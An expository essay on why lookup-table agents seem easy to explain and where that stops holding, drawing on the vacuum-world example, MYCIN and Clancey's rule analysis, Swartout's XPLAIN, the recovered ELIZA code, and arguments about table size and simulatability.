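# Why lookup-table agents are easy to explain, and where that stops being true

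## What a table-driven agent is, and what it means to explain an output

A table-driven agent is a program that chooses each action by looking up everything it has perceived so far in a stored table and taking the action listed beside it. It is about the simplest agent design in artificial intelligence, and textbooks present it mainly to show why nobody builds large systems that way. It is also a useful test case for explanation, because whoever wrote the table seems able to explain anything the agent does by pointing to the row and saying why it is there. Few people would claim the same for a program that works out its answer over millions of internal steps. How far this contrast holds depends on who or what filled the table, how big it is, and what counts as an explanation.

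### The program

The standard version of the design comes from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (Russell and Norvig, 1995). Its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it. A percept is a single input, such as a keystroke or a reading from a dirt sensor. The agent's percept sequence is the complete record of what it has perceived so far.

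The table-driven program keeps two things in memory from one call to the next. One is the percept sequence, which starts empty. The other is the table, complete before the agent starts. Each row, or entry, pairs one percept sequence with one action. When a new percept arrives, the program runs three lines:

1. Append the percept to the end of the stored sequence.
2. Look up the whole sequence in the table.
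3. Return the action listed there.

No step compares actions or looks ahead. All of the agent's competence sits in the entries.

The program's second line looks up the entire percept history, so an agent that has perceived three things searches for a key three percepts long, and a fourth percept sends it to a different row. The agent never uses the same entry twice in a single run, because the sequence is longer each time.

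### One function, several programs

The textbook distinguishes the agent function, a mathematical mapping from percept sequences to actions, from the agent program, the procedure that computes this mapping on a machine. According to the chapter's third-edition version, also called *Intelligent Agents*, the function takes the whole percept history, while the program receives only the current percept and must store any earlier ones it needs.

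A calculator's square-root key shows why the separation matters. Russell and Norvig describe it in two ways. The first is a table of inputs and the values to display: 1.000000000000000 for 1.0, 1.048808848170152 for 1.1, and so on. The second is a short program that uses Newton's method. Starting from z = 1, it repeatedly replaces z with z − (z² − x)/(2z) and stops when z² is within 10⁻¹⁵ of x. For x = 1.1, the first pass gives 1.05, the second gives about 1.0488095, and the third agrees with the table to twelve decimal places.

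Someone who saw only the keys and the display could not tell whether the device used a table or Newton's method, but the correct explanation of how 1.048808848170152 came to be on the screen depends on which it used. A table-driven program found the row for 1.1, while a program using Newton's method computed a series of guesses, each from the one before. Any claim that an agent is easy to explain because it is a lookup table is therefore a claim about its program. The agent function alone cannot support that claim, because every agent function can be described by a table, however the agent works.

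### The vacuum cleaner with two squares

The textbook's running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A on the left and B on the right, each clean or dirty. The agent perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. That makes four possible percepts, and four sequences of length one:

| Percept sequence | Action |
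|---|---|
| (A, Clean) | Right |
| (A, Dirty) | Suck |
| (B, Clean) | Left |
| (B, Dirty) | Suck |

These rows cover only the first percept. After a second percept, the agent needs a row for each of the sixteen possible sequences of length two, and the number quadruples with each further percept, so the table soon becomes too large for any designer to write. Even toy versions tend to have missing rows. *The Vacuum World*, a notebook of Python code that accompanies the book, contains a working table of ten entries: the four above, four of length two and two of length three. If both squares start clean, an agent that begins on A moves right, perceives (B, Clean), and has no entry for that two-percept sequence.

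In the textbook's table, the action depends only on the last percept. For example, the history (A, Clean), (A, Dirty) leads to Suck, just as (A, Dirty) does. A much smaller program can therefore compute the same function. A simple reflex agent uses condition-action rules to choose an action from only the current percept. Three rules are enough for the vacuum cleaner. If the square is dirty, the agent sucks. If the square is clean, it moves right from A and left from B.

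The replacement works because this function depends only on the current percept, but other functions also depend on earlier ones. Suppose the designer awards one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, deducts one point for every move, and knows that clean squares stay clean. An agent that starts on B and perceives (B, Clean) should go to A to check it. An agent with the history (A, Clean), (B, Clean) has seen both squares clean and should do nothing. The latest percept is the same in both cases, so no set of rules on the current percept can produce both actions. A table over percept sequences can, because it has a row for each history, and so can a reflex agent that remembers which squares it has already seen clean.

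### What one can ask about an output

In the original table, an agent with the history (A, Clean), (B, Clean) moves left. A trace explains how the agent arrived at that move by giving a step-by-step account of how the program produced the output. The program received (B, Clean), appended it to the stored sequence, found the matching row and returned Left.

The person might instead want to know why Left is sensible. That calls for a justification, an account of why the output is right or why the designer wanted it. If moves carry no penalty, the designer can answer that going back and forth does no harm and the agent scores as well as any agent could. If each move loses a point, the trace stays the same but that justification no longer holds, because, according to *Intelligent Agents*, an agent that keeps oscillating between clean squares will then do badly.

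Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, made the same distinction for expert systems, which are programs that give specialist advice in fields such as medicine. In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows tried out a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis, and asked questions aloud as they used it. Some questions were about method, such as how the program calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body. A system that can translate its own code into English can answer those. Other questions asked for reasons. One subject asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction in the dose. The reason was that the patient was due to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program could lower the dose correctly without containing that medical fact. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is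 for. The trials were informal and the transcripts were not formally analyzed, so they are evidence that people ask both kinds of question, but not much evidence of how often.

The subjects also had trouble understanding what the program's questions meant, such as whether a patient's kidney function is "stable" if it is steadily abnormal. A reader of the vacuum table could similarly ask how much dust makes a square Dirty, and neither a trace nor a justification of the move would contain the answer.

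Swartout's gap is extreme in a lookup table. Each entry holds only a percept sequence and an action. The reason for the action, if there ever was one, is in the designer's head or notes.

Later researchers kept traces and justifications separate. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) gave twenty practising auditors a simulated diagnostic system that offered both, along with a third type of explanation they called strategy. This third type adds little for a table-driven agent, because its strategy is always to look up the answer. According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), many early expert systems only read out their rules, and developers added justifications when users found that inadequate. The review also warns that justification can become persuasion.

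That warning matters for anyone who relies on a designer's word. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), a critique of research on explainable AI, reserves "explanation" for the actual reasons behind a decision and calls a set of good reasons for it a justification. The two can coincide, but they can also differ, because a clever person can find a good reason for almost any row, including one typed by mistake. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) raises the converse objection that explanations of algorithms show how a decision came about but leave out why anyone took it. It credits Berlin's data protection authority with being the first to require a justification where automatic data processing plays a part in a decision.

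"Why" can ask for a cause or a purpose. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology can offer the field, uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and for no purpose, while ball bearings are round because designers want them round. Both questions have answers for a table entry that a person wrote for a purpose. If an entry got into the table some other way, "how come?" still has an answer, but it is much less obvious whether "what for?" does.

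### What would have happened on another input

People also ask what the agent would have done if things had been different. Miller groups these what-if questions with questions about how an event happened, and notes that why-questions usually involve a contrast between what happened and some alternative. His example is an imaginary image classifier for arthropods that has a small table of features. It labels a picture a spider rather than a beetle because the animal has eight legs, and the table lists beetles as having six.

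One can answer a what-if question about a table-driven agent by reading a different row of the table, provided the question supplies a whole alternative history. If it changes only one percept in a run, one also needs knowledge of the environment to work out which percepts would have followed. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has perceived (A, Clean), (B, Clean), and someone asks what its second action would have been if A had been dirty at the start. The row for (A, Dirty), (B, Clean) gives the wrong answer, because that history would never have arisen. The agent would have sucked up the dirt, stayed where it was and perceived (A, Clean) next, so the correct row is the one for (A, Dirty), (A, Clean).

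### One output or all of them

An explanation can cover a single output or the agent's behaviour as a whole. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) calls the first local and the second global, and describes global explanation as finding which input features matter most overall. The global explanation for the reflex vacuum cleaner is short: if the square is dirty, that alone determines the action, and location matters only if the square is clean.

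*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formally defines global and local explanations. Let f be the system in question. A simpler model T is a global explanation of f if it has low complexity and approximates f well over the whole region of inputs that matters for the task. It is a local explanation at an input x* if it has low complexity and approximates f well on all inputs within some distance r of x*.

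A lookup table matches its own agent function everywhere, so its error is zero, but a large table still fails the definition of a global explanation because it is not simple. Being able to explain any single output on request therefore does not amount to having an explanation of the agent. The three reflex rules meet the definition because they have zero error and are simple. A statement such as "if the square is dirty, suck" falls between local and global, since it covers half of all possible histories. This fits the view in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) that local and global are fuzzy notions and that a model can fall anywhere between them.

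### Explaining and predicting

Predicting an agent's output is also different from explaining it. According to *Intelligent Agents*, one could in principle build a table for any agent by trying every percept sequence and recording what the agent does. With that record, a person could correctly predict every action of a deterministic agent, but could not tell whether the agent used a table, three rules or Newton's method, or what any action was for.

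A designer can also explain an agent's behavior without being able to predict it. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has no location sensor and perceives only Clean or Dirty. If it always moves left from a clean square, it will never leave A when it starts there, and if it always moves right, it will never leave B. The textbook solves this by having the agent flip a coin to choose a direction, which gets it to the other square in two steps on average. The designer can fully explain how each move is produced and why the coin is needed, but can't predict which way the agent will move next.

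Writers use "explainable" and "interpretable" loosely, and often as synonyms. Here, both words have the meaning Miller adopts for interpretability, which is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. "Explicable" is narrower and takes the designer's point of view, as does the Lovelace Test for machine creativity. An output is explicable if its designer can correctly explain how and why it came about.

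## Why a designer can explain a table written by hand

Suppose one person has written every row of a small table, and someone asks her about one of the agent's actions. The case for thinking that she can always answer correctly has four premises:

1. Each output is the content of one entry.
2. The input alone selects that entry, in one step.
3. No other entry affects the output.
4. The designer wrote the entry and knows why.

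The input is the whole percept sequence. The first three premises describe the program, and together they are enough to trace its output and answer a what-if question. A justification can come only from the designer's knowledge.

### What the lookup provides

The vacuum cleaner that has perceived (A, Clean), (B, Clean) moves left because the table's row for that history contains Left. The percepts alone select the row, so a person with a log of the run can find it without knowing anything else about the state of the machine. No other row has any effect at this point, so the agent would still move left if the rest of the table were blank. To find out what the agent would do after a different history, a person needs only the row for that history. Mistakes are also easy to correct, since rewriting a row changes the agent's response to that history and no other.

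Anyone with the table, the log and the three-line program can give the same trace as the designer who wrote the rows. But if she lost her notes and forgot the project, nobody could say with confidence why the agent goes back to A. She may have wanted it to keep patrolling because moves carried no penalty, or she may have expected A to get dirty again, and she would have written the same row for either reason.

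An entry's justification, unlike its trace, also depends on other entries. Moving right from a clean A is sensible because the agent will suck up any dirt it finds on B. If someone changed the row for (A, Clean), (B, Dirty) from Suck to Left, moving right would become pointless, even though its own row and trace would not change. To justify one entry, the designer has to remember what she intended other entries to do, which is easy with a dozen rows but much harder with a million.

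A person can also write an entry without knowing the reason for it. An assistant can copy rows from a colleague's list without knowing why any of them is there, and an expert can reliably write correct rows without being able to say what makes them correct. Both happened when researchers began to put medical expertise into programs.

### MYCIN and the tetracycline rule

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections such as meningitis and the drugs to treat them. Computer scientists and physicians wrote its medical knowledge as if-then rules. Unlike a lookup table, MYCIN chained rules together, so the conclusion of one could satisfy a condition of another, and a single piece of advice could depend on many rules. But each rule resembles a table entry because it pairs a condition with a conclusion and leaves out the reason. This makes MYCIN a good test of whether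 the people who write entries know why those entries are right.

One of its rules was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." It puzzled William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the project in January 1975, so much that he wrote an essay about it that April. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he knew what all the words meant but could not understand why the rule was correct. (He remembers the age limit as seven.)

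The reason is that tetracycline settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, and people do not want black teeth. Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited reprint of his 1983 article on MYCIN, that the rule base contains none of this. The program needs only the age and the name of the drug to give the right advice. Wallis and Shortliffe give a second example, a rule for choosing the antibiotic carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside. The rule leaves out the fact that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

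MYCIN did have an explanation facility. When the program asked a question, the user could type WHY, and it would print the rule that required the answer. In one sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether a patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defenses against infection. The user types WHY three times. The replies lead from there to whether the patient is immunosuppressed, then to whether he has received corticosteroids, and finally to a rule that treats steroids as evidence that *E. coli* or one of two other bacteria is causing the meningitis. The replies are a good trace of the program's reasoning, but none includes the reason for the steroid rule, which is that steroids weaken the immune response and allow bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection.

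Clancey ran into this gap when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, through a tutoring program called GUIDON. The students needed reasons, and GUIDON had none to give them. He then studied the rule base and found that the rules had four kinds of justification:

- Identification rules classify something by its properties, as when the shape and staining of an organism suggest its genus.
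- World fact rules rest on common knowledge, such as that male patients are not pregnant.
- Domain fact rules follow from definitions. If the gut absorbs a drug poorly and the patient swallowed it, then by definition the patient has not received it adequately.
- Causal rules, including the tetracycline rule, depend on some underlying process.

Clancey thinks it is enough to state the property, the common fact and the definition. Causal rules need more explanation, because a process has steps and each step has finer steps inside it. A full explanation of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the theory of chemical bonding. Most people are satisfied with an explanation that stops at discolored teeth, since they already understand why that is bad. Knowing why is therefore a matter of degree, and how much a designer needs to know depends on who is asking.

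### A table of protein levels

One of MYCIN's rules was itself a small lookup table. It took the level of protein in a patient's cerebrospinal fluid, the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, and returned a number for how strongly that level counted for or against each type of meningitis. These are its values for two of the types:

| Protein level | Bacterial | Viral |
|---|---|---|
| Below 41 | 0.5 against | 0.7 for |
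| 41 to 100 | 0.1 for | 0.4 for |
| 100 to 200 | 0.3 for | no entry |
| 200 to 300 | 0.4 for | 0.5 against |
| 300 or more | 0.4 for | 0.6 against |

Clancey found that an expert could explain this table at three levels. The first was close to the rows, with the expert thinking of viral infections below 40 and bacterial, fungal or tuberculous ones above 100. The second was that a low protein level suggests an acute process and a high one a severe or long-lasting process. The third was that infection in the meninges, the membranes around the brain, stimulates protein production. Each step up replaces several entries with a more general idea, as three rules replaced the whole table for the vacuum cleaner.

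The expert's account explains why the evidence shifts from viral to bacterial as protein rises, but not why the first boundary is at 41, or why the support for bacterial meningitis is 0.3 in one row and 0.4 in the next. The individual numbers are hard to justify because they had no single meaning. According to Clancey, the numbers in MYCIN's causal rules generally combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing a treatment. Someone could have had a good reason to write a fairly high number without having any reason to choose 0.4 over 0.35.

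### Experts who could not justify their rules

A pharmacologist could at least explain the tetracycline rule. But when Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify other rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not say why the rules were correct. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Clancey gives no counts, so it is unclear how common this was. His explanation is that the steps between a finding and a conclusion are usually the same from one patient to the next, so an experienced doctor stops going through them. Some doctors may never have learned them.

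An expert's reason can also be false. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the cerebrospinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biologists later discredited this explanation, but the rule still works, and the phrase "bacteria eat glucose" still helps students remember it. An output is explicable only if the designer's account of it is correct, so a designer who sincerely gave this reason would not have explained the output.

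How much this weakens the argument depends on what the questioner wants to know. A physician asked why she put an entry in the table can truthfully answer that she learned it in training or that it has worked for her patients, but that answer is not enough to explain why the output is right. A designer who writes a table by hand is well placed to explain why she chose its entries, but she may not understand the subject.

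The difference matters when a rule should not apply. Clancey describes a young child with an infection that could be fatal. Tetracycline would not kill the child, so a doctor who knows that the rule against tetracycline exists to prevent stained teeth may break it. He also describes meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, an organism that patients normally encountered in the San Joaquin Valley. Unusual winds carried it to the San Francisco Bay Area, where people who had not traveled to the valley became ill. A doctor who knew how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases, but MYCIN's rules could not diagnose them.

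*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981), the original version of the analysis, adds that people other than the original authors found the rules hard to modify. When the group reorganized the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with those authors to find out what each part was for. Some conditions had little to do with diagnosis. A rule about alcoholism, for instance, first checked that the patient was over 17, because the authors assumed that children are not alcoholics. MYCIN also tried competing rules in the order people had entered them, which had no medical purpose. If a user asked why one question came before another, this was often the only true answer. A table-driven agent avoids that problem because reordering its rows doesn't change its behavior.

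Clancey originally thought of a justification as objective documentation that a rule was correct. By 1993 he preferred to call it a design rationale, a record of what was wrong with the previous version given how people had used it, and thought that changing circumstances could supply any number of reasons for or against a rule. By then he was also somewhat embarrassed to have labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and thought it would have been more accurate to call them the team's representations of what three doctors knew. When a team writes a table, the person who knows the reason for a row may not be the one who typed it.

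### XPLAIN: keeping the reasons with the program

An obvious remedy is to add a third column to the table giving the reason for each row. Expert systems had an equivalent called canned text, which a programmer writes in advance for the computer to display as an explanation. Swartout lists several problems with it. Someone can change the program without changing the text, so the text may no longer match what the program does. The programmer has to anticipate every question. The computer also has no representation of what the text means, so it cannot draw an analogy or give a shorter version.

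He had also worked with the alternative, translating code directly into English. The digitalis program that he had medical staff try out in 1979 could already do this. Its explanations always matched the code, but they included the bookkeeping as well as the medicine. When asked how it had dealt with a patient's myxedema, a thyroid disease, the program reported adding the disease to one internal list, removing it from another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. A doctor would have had to guess from this that the program was about to lower the dose.

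With Swartout's XPLAIN, the developer supplies two bodies of knowledge instead of writing the program directly. The domain model contains facts, such as that low potassium makes parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its rhythm, which can lead to a dangerous disturbance called ventricular fibrillation. The domain principles are general methods. One of them, simplified, is to reduce the dose of any drug if the patient has a finding that could make that drug more dangerous, and otherwise to leave the dose unchanged.

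An automatic programmer then writes the code by breaking a general goal into more specific ones:

1. It starts from "administer digitalis" and derives subgoals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity.
2. It finds the principle for that subgoal and searches the domain model for findings that fit. There are two, low potassium and high calcium, because each can contribute to the same dangerous rhythm as too much digitalis.
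3. It fills in the general method once for each finding, which gives one step for potassium and another for calcium.
4. It continues until every goal is a basic operation, such as multiplying two numbers.

While building a program, XPLAIN saves the tree of goals and the facts it used at each branch. When the finished program requests a patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?", it uses this record to answer that it is anticipating digitalis toxicity. Low potassium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to rhythm disturbances, so the program lowers the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then types "why?" about calcium, the answer is shorter and compares calcium with potassium. The old program answered the calcium question by listing its goals, which were to begin therapy, to check sensitivities as part of that, and to check the sensitivity due to calcium.

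For an agent with hand-written entries, a similar record would reduce the dependence on the designer's memory. It would also keep each entry with its reason, because the same derivation would produce both. XPLAIN lets developers write some parts by hand, but it can only translate those parts into English, not justify them.

Having to state reasons explicitly also exposed a mistake. The old program treated myxedema, like high calcium, as something that made patients more sensitive to digitalis. XPLAIN's principle applies only to findings whose effects at least add to those of the drug, and myxedema did not meet this condition. Swartout went back to the medical literature and learned that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. Myxedema therefore belonged in the program's model of excretion. Although a person had written the old step deliberately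 and for a purpose, it would have been wrong to justify it by saying that the disease increases sensitivity.

The main drawback of XPLAIN is that someone has to put the facts and methods into a form that a program can use, and choosing that form was a large part of the work. Swartout argues that this work is unavoidable if explanations are to rest on an understanding of the program, and that once it is done, generating the code is relatively easy. He had rebuilt major portions of the old program but not, for example, the routines for judging whether a patient was improving.

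XPLAIN's justifications also have limits. It can report that it multiplied a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 because of high calcium, but it can't justify the 0.8, because the causal links in its domain model have no numerical weights and the developer has to supply such numbers. It can't explain the conditions on its principles either, including the one that ruled out myxedema. It also uses the facts in the domain model without justifying them, so a person still has to know why they are true. If a developer entered a false causal link, XPLAIN would produce a clear and consistent justification from it.

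Swartout thought that working out the reasons behind a finished program from its code would take about as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN already needs, and would add the problem of ambiguity, since different reasons can lead to the same code. Working them out from a table is even harder because a table has so little structure to go on, as with the vacuum cleaner's move back to A.

### ELIZA and readers who are not the designer

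Most people who want an explanation can't ask the designer. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, shows how much they can find out without him. It holds typed conversations, most famously in the style of a psychotherapist. Its replies depend on a script, which Weizenbaum kept separate from the program so that other people could write their own.

ELIZA, the program described in Weizenbaum (1966), scans a sentence for keywords and gives priority to those with a higher rank. Its script lists templates for splitting the sentence under each keyword, and patterns for a reply under each template. One template looks for "you" and later "me", with any words around and between them. In "It seems that you hate me", it isolates "hate", and the reply pattern produces "What makes you think I hate you". If the sentence has no keyword, ELIZA prints a stock remark or, under certain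 conditions, returns to something the user said earlier. In the published conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there, which she had mentioned near the beginning.

The premises about lookup do not quite hold for the script, although it looks like a table. An entry contains a pattern, which ELIZA completes with the user's own words. ELIZA works through the available patterns in turn, so the latest sentence does not determine which one it uses. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) reports that typing "your spoon is too big" into the original program four times produced four different replies. Whether ELIZA uses an entry also depends on the other entries. The team added a new keyword, "hi", with a reply pattern, and then typed "hi to all my friends". ELIZA answered "YOUR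 FRIENDS" because "my" had a higher rank. Raising the rank of "hi" stopped ELIZA from using the unchanged entry for "my", and the same sentence produced "GOODBYE TO ALL YOUR FRIENDS".

The whole conversation determines ELIZA's reply, as it would for a table-driven agent, but Weizenbaum did not write a row for every conversation. To explain a reply, a reader has to compare the ranks of the keywords, find the template that fits and know how often ELIZA has already used it. This is tedious but possible for a short conversation and a script of a few pages.

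Weizenbaum wrote that once someone explains the inner workings of such a program plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away" and what remains is a collection of procedures that anyone can understand. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and stops regarding the program as intelligent. Weizenbaum said he wrote his paper to bring about this change of mind. He had been interested in such illusions for some time. His first article, in 1962, was called "How to make a computer appear intelligent" and described a simple board-game strategy that gave an impression of spontaneity (Shrager, 2024, *ELIZA Reinterpreted*).

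At least one reader reacted as Weizenbaum predicted. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research company BBN, read the 1966 paper, bet that he could write something similar, and produced a close imitation in the language Lisp. His version spread through the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, while the original stayed on a machine not connected to it. According to Lane and colleagues, computer scientists then believed for about fifty years that ELIZA was a Lisp program, when Weizenbaum had used a language called MAD with his own extension, SLIP. Cosell could reproduce ELIZA's behavior from the paper's description, but many people who knew that behavior well were still wrong about the original program.

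### What the recovered code revealed

In 2021, Jeff Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of ELIZA's original code among Weizenbaum's papers. The program and its supporting functions came to about 2,600 lines, mostly without comments. Lane and colleagues could see from reading the code that it was a somewhat different version, because it lacked several features described in the 1966 paper. They could not tell whether it worked, and concluded that the best way to find out was to run it.

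The team typed in most of ELIZA's code by hand and ran it on an emulator of the 1960s computer. Some functions were missing from the printout. One of them, LETTER, did not appear in any manual. The team inferred from the surrounding code that LETTER sorted characters into 14 categories, and they wrote a replacement. They also corrected a single wrong character that crashed the program at the first line of conversation. ELIZA was running again by December 21, 2024. With a corrected copy of the published script, it reproduced the 1966 conversation almost exactly, which is good evidence that the team had understood both the code and what was missing from it.

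There were two exceptions. In one line, the team had to replace "I'm" with "I am" to avoid garbled output. The other was the sentence "You are like my father in some ways", which produces "WHAT RESEMBLANCE DO YOU SEE" in the 1966 paper and "= DIT" in the recovered program, because the script uses a feature that this version lacks. The entry is the same in both cases, but a different program reads it. The four-premise argument depends on the assumption that the program reads entries as the designer expects. Anyone can check this for a three-line lookup program, but it is much harder to check for ELIZA.

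The program also crashes if the user types a number, as in "you are 999 today". SLIP treats the number as a memory address, which ELIZA then follows to an arbitrary place. Nothing in the script would lead a reader to expect this, and Lane and colleagues, who explained the crash afterward, think it would have been very hard to discover by reading the code. Weizenbaum may have been right that each procedure is easy to understand, but the crash comes from how several of them work together, and there is no sign that he knew about it.

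The team had more trouble working out why the program was written as it was than how it works. The code contains a complete teaching mode, which lets a user type a plus sign and then add, replace or re-rank entries in the middle of a conversation. The team can describe all seven of its commands and show them working. Weizenbaum mentioned this ability only once, in passing, although he gave it as the reason for the program's name. The team guesses that he gave up the teaching mode because the computer already had text editors.

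Accounts differ on what ELIZA was for. Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, which draws on conversations with Weizenbaum, presents it as a simulation or caricature of a psychotherapist. Shrager argues from the title of the 1966 paper and a recently discovered manuscript that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on how people and machines communicate, including how they misinterpret each other. Weizenbaum did, however, publish his reason for choosing a psychotherapist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, and does not conclude that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats.

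## How size defeats the designer

A designer can remember why she wrote each of a dozen rows, and a patient reader can follow the few pages of ELIZA's script. But a table with a row for every percept sequence soon becomes too large for the designer to remember or the reader to follow.

### Counting the entries

Suppose there are P possible percepts, and the agent receives T of them in its lifetime. There are P sequences of length one. Each can continue in P ways, which makes P² sequences of length two, P³ of length three, and so on up to Pᵀ. The agent looks up its history at every step and not just at the end, so the table needs rows for all of these lengths:

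P + P² + P³ + … + Pᵀ

If P is more than one, this sum equals P(Pᵀ − 1)/(P − 1). The vacuum cleaner has four possible percepts, so a lifetime of three steps requires 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 entries. The last column below is calculated for a designer who writes one entry every ten seconds, eight hours a day.

| Lifetime in steps | Entries | Time to write them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84 | 14 minutes |
| 5 | 1,364 | just under 4 hours |
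| 10 | 1,398,100 | 485 days |
| 20 | about 1.5 trillion | 509 million days |

About three quarters of the rows in each of these tables are for the last step. At 133 steps, the table for a vacuum cleaner with only two squares to clean has more than 10⁸⁰ rows, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A table for the 1,000-step lifetime over which the textbook scores the agent would have about 10⁶⁰² rows.

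The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* uses chess and driving as examples. In the first edition (1995), the chapter *Intelligent Agents* puts the table for a chess-playing agent at about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, or roughly 10¹⁵⁴. The fourth edition says at least 10¹⁵⁰ and adds an automated taxi with a single camera. The camera takes 30 pictures a second, each with 1080 × 720 pixels and 24 bits of color per pixel. Each picture is about 18.7 million bits, so an hour of driving produces 108,000 pictures totaling about two trillion bits. The number of possible hours of video is therefore 2 to the power of about two trillion, and the book gives the size of the table as over 10 to the power of 600 billion. A table for typed conversation would grow in the same way.

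According to the fourth edition, this approach is doomed because no physical agent could store the table, no designer would have time to write it, and no agent could learn all the right entries from experience. The first edition adds that an agent whose actions are all built in would be lost if its environment changed unexpectedly. But both editions accept that the program would do what its designer wants if someone could fill in the table correctly.

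Of these reasons, the designer's lack of time most weakens the argument that lookup-table agents are easy to explain. With unlimited storage, the agent would still find each output in a single entry, and no other entry would affect it. But nobody could explain most entries by giving the designer's reason for writing them, because no one would have time to write more than a tiny fraction of the table.

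### Reading one row and surveying them all

The ten-step vacuum table is more realistic, since one determined person could write it in about two years. She could still trace any output. If the rows were in order, she could find any of the 1,398,100 in at most 21 comparisons by repeatedly halving the search, and she could answer what-if questions just as quickly.

Claims about the agent's behavior as a whole are much harder to support. To show that the vacuum cleaner never leaves a dirty square without cleaning it, she would have to check 699,050 rows, because half of all histories end with a dirty square. Mistakes also become hard to find. If she made one slip in every ten thousand rows, the table would contain about 140 wrong entries, each with a good trace. When one of them produced an odd move, she might not remember whether she had intended it.

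A computer could check all 699,050 rows almost instantly and list the exceptions. This helps only with questions that someone has thought to ask, and it doesn't give anyone a picture of the whole table. It is also impossible for a table with 10¹⁵⁰ rows, which wouldn't fit in memory.

### Simulatability

A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once and, in a reasonable time, work by hand through every calculation that leads from an input to the output. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) proposes this as the strictest sense in which a model can be transparent.

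Lipton notes that these two demands can differ in a decision tree, where each branch is a series of questions that ends in an output. The total number of questions in the tree may grow much faster than the number on any one branch. He therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for one output. A large lookup table is an extreme example. Producing an output from the ten-step vacuum table takes very little work, but nobody can contemplate its 1.4 million rows at once.

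A model is simulatable if a person can work through its calculations in a reasonable time, but what counts as reasonable is subjective. Lipton argues that, because human cognition is so limited, this ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. People may disagree about whether a table with a thousand rows is simulatable, but not about a table that lists a move for every chess position.

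In "The Mythos of Model Interpretability", Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. An unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. This is a conceptual argument, not an experimental finding, but an example is easy to construct. Suppose an agent sees 20 switches and must report whether an odd number of them are on. A table needs a row for each of the 1,048,576 combinations. A decision tree that checks one switch at a time needs just as many branches, because flipping any switch changes the answer.

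A small neural network can do the same job with 20 simple units and an output. The first unit turns on if at least one switch is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output adds the first unit, subtracts the second, adds the third, and keeps alternating. If five switches are on, the first five units turn on, and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means odd. If four are on, the output is 0, which means even. Most people could understand this whole network in a few minutes.

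The example makes neural networks look easier to explain than they often are, because a person chose every unit for a purpose. A network that learned the task from examples might have units with no obvious meaning. Lipton describes a separate kind of transparency, decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Each row of the switch table has such an explanation, however many rows there are.

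Later surveys use the same categories. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes algorithmic transparency as the ability to understand the procedure that generates an output. Its example is a classifier that finds the most similar stored case and copies its label, which is nearly a lookup table. It adds that a person could not work out a decision by thought alone from a very large number of simple rules. A huge table is therefore decomposable and algorithmically transparent, but not simulatable. A simulatable model has to be small, so *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees.

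### What studies of readers have found

There is little evidence on how large a table, tree or list of rules can get before people lose track of it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) points out that most research on predictive models then aimed to make them more accurate. Researchers also have no standard test of simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) gave people multiple-choice questions about the output of a formula and counted the correct answers. Earlier researchers had asked people to estimate the output of a linear model and measured how far off they were.

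Many learning algorithms use a model's size, such as the number of leaves in a tree, to measure how hard it is to understand. *Comprehensibility of classification trees* argues that size is related to comprehensibility, but that user studies show it is too crude a measure by itself. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* adds that relying on size can produce models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible.

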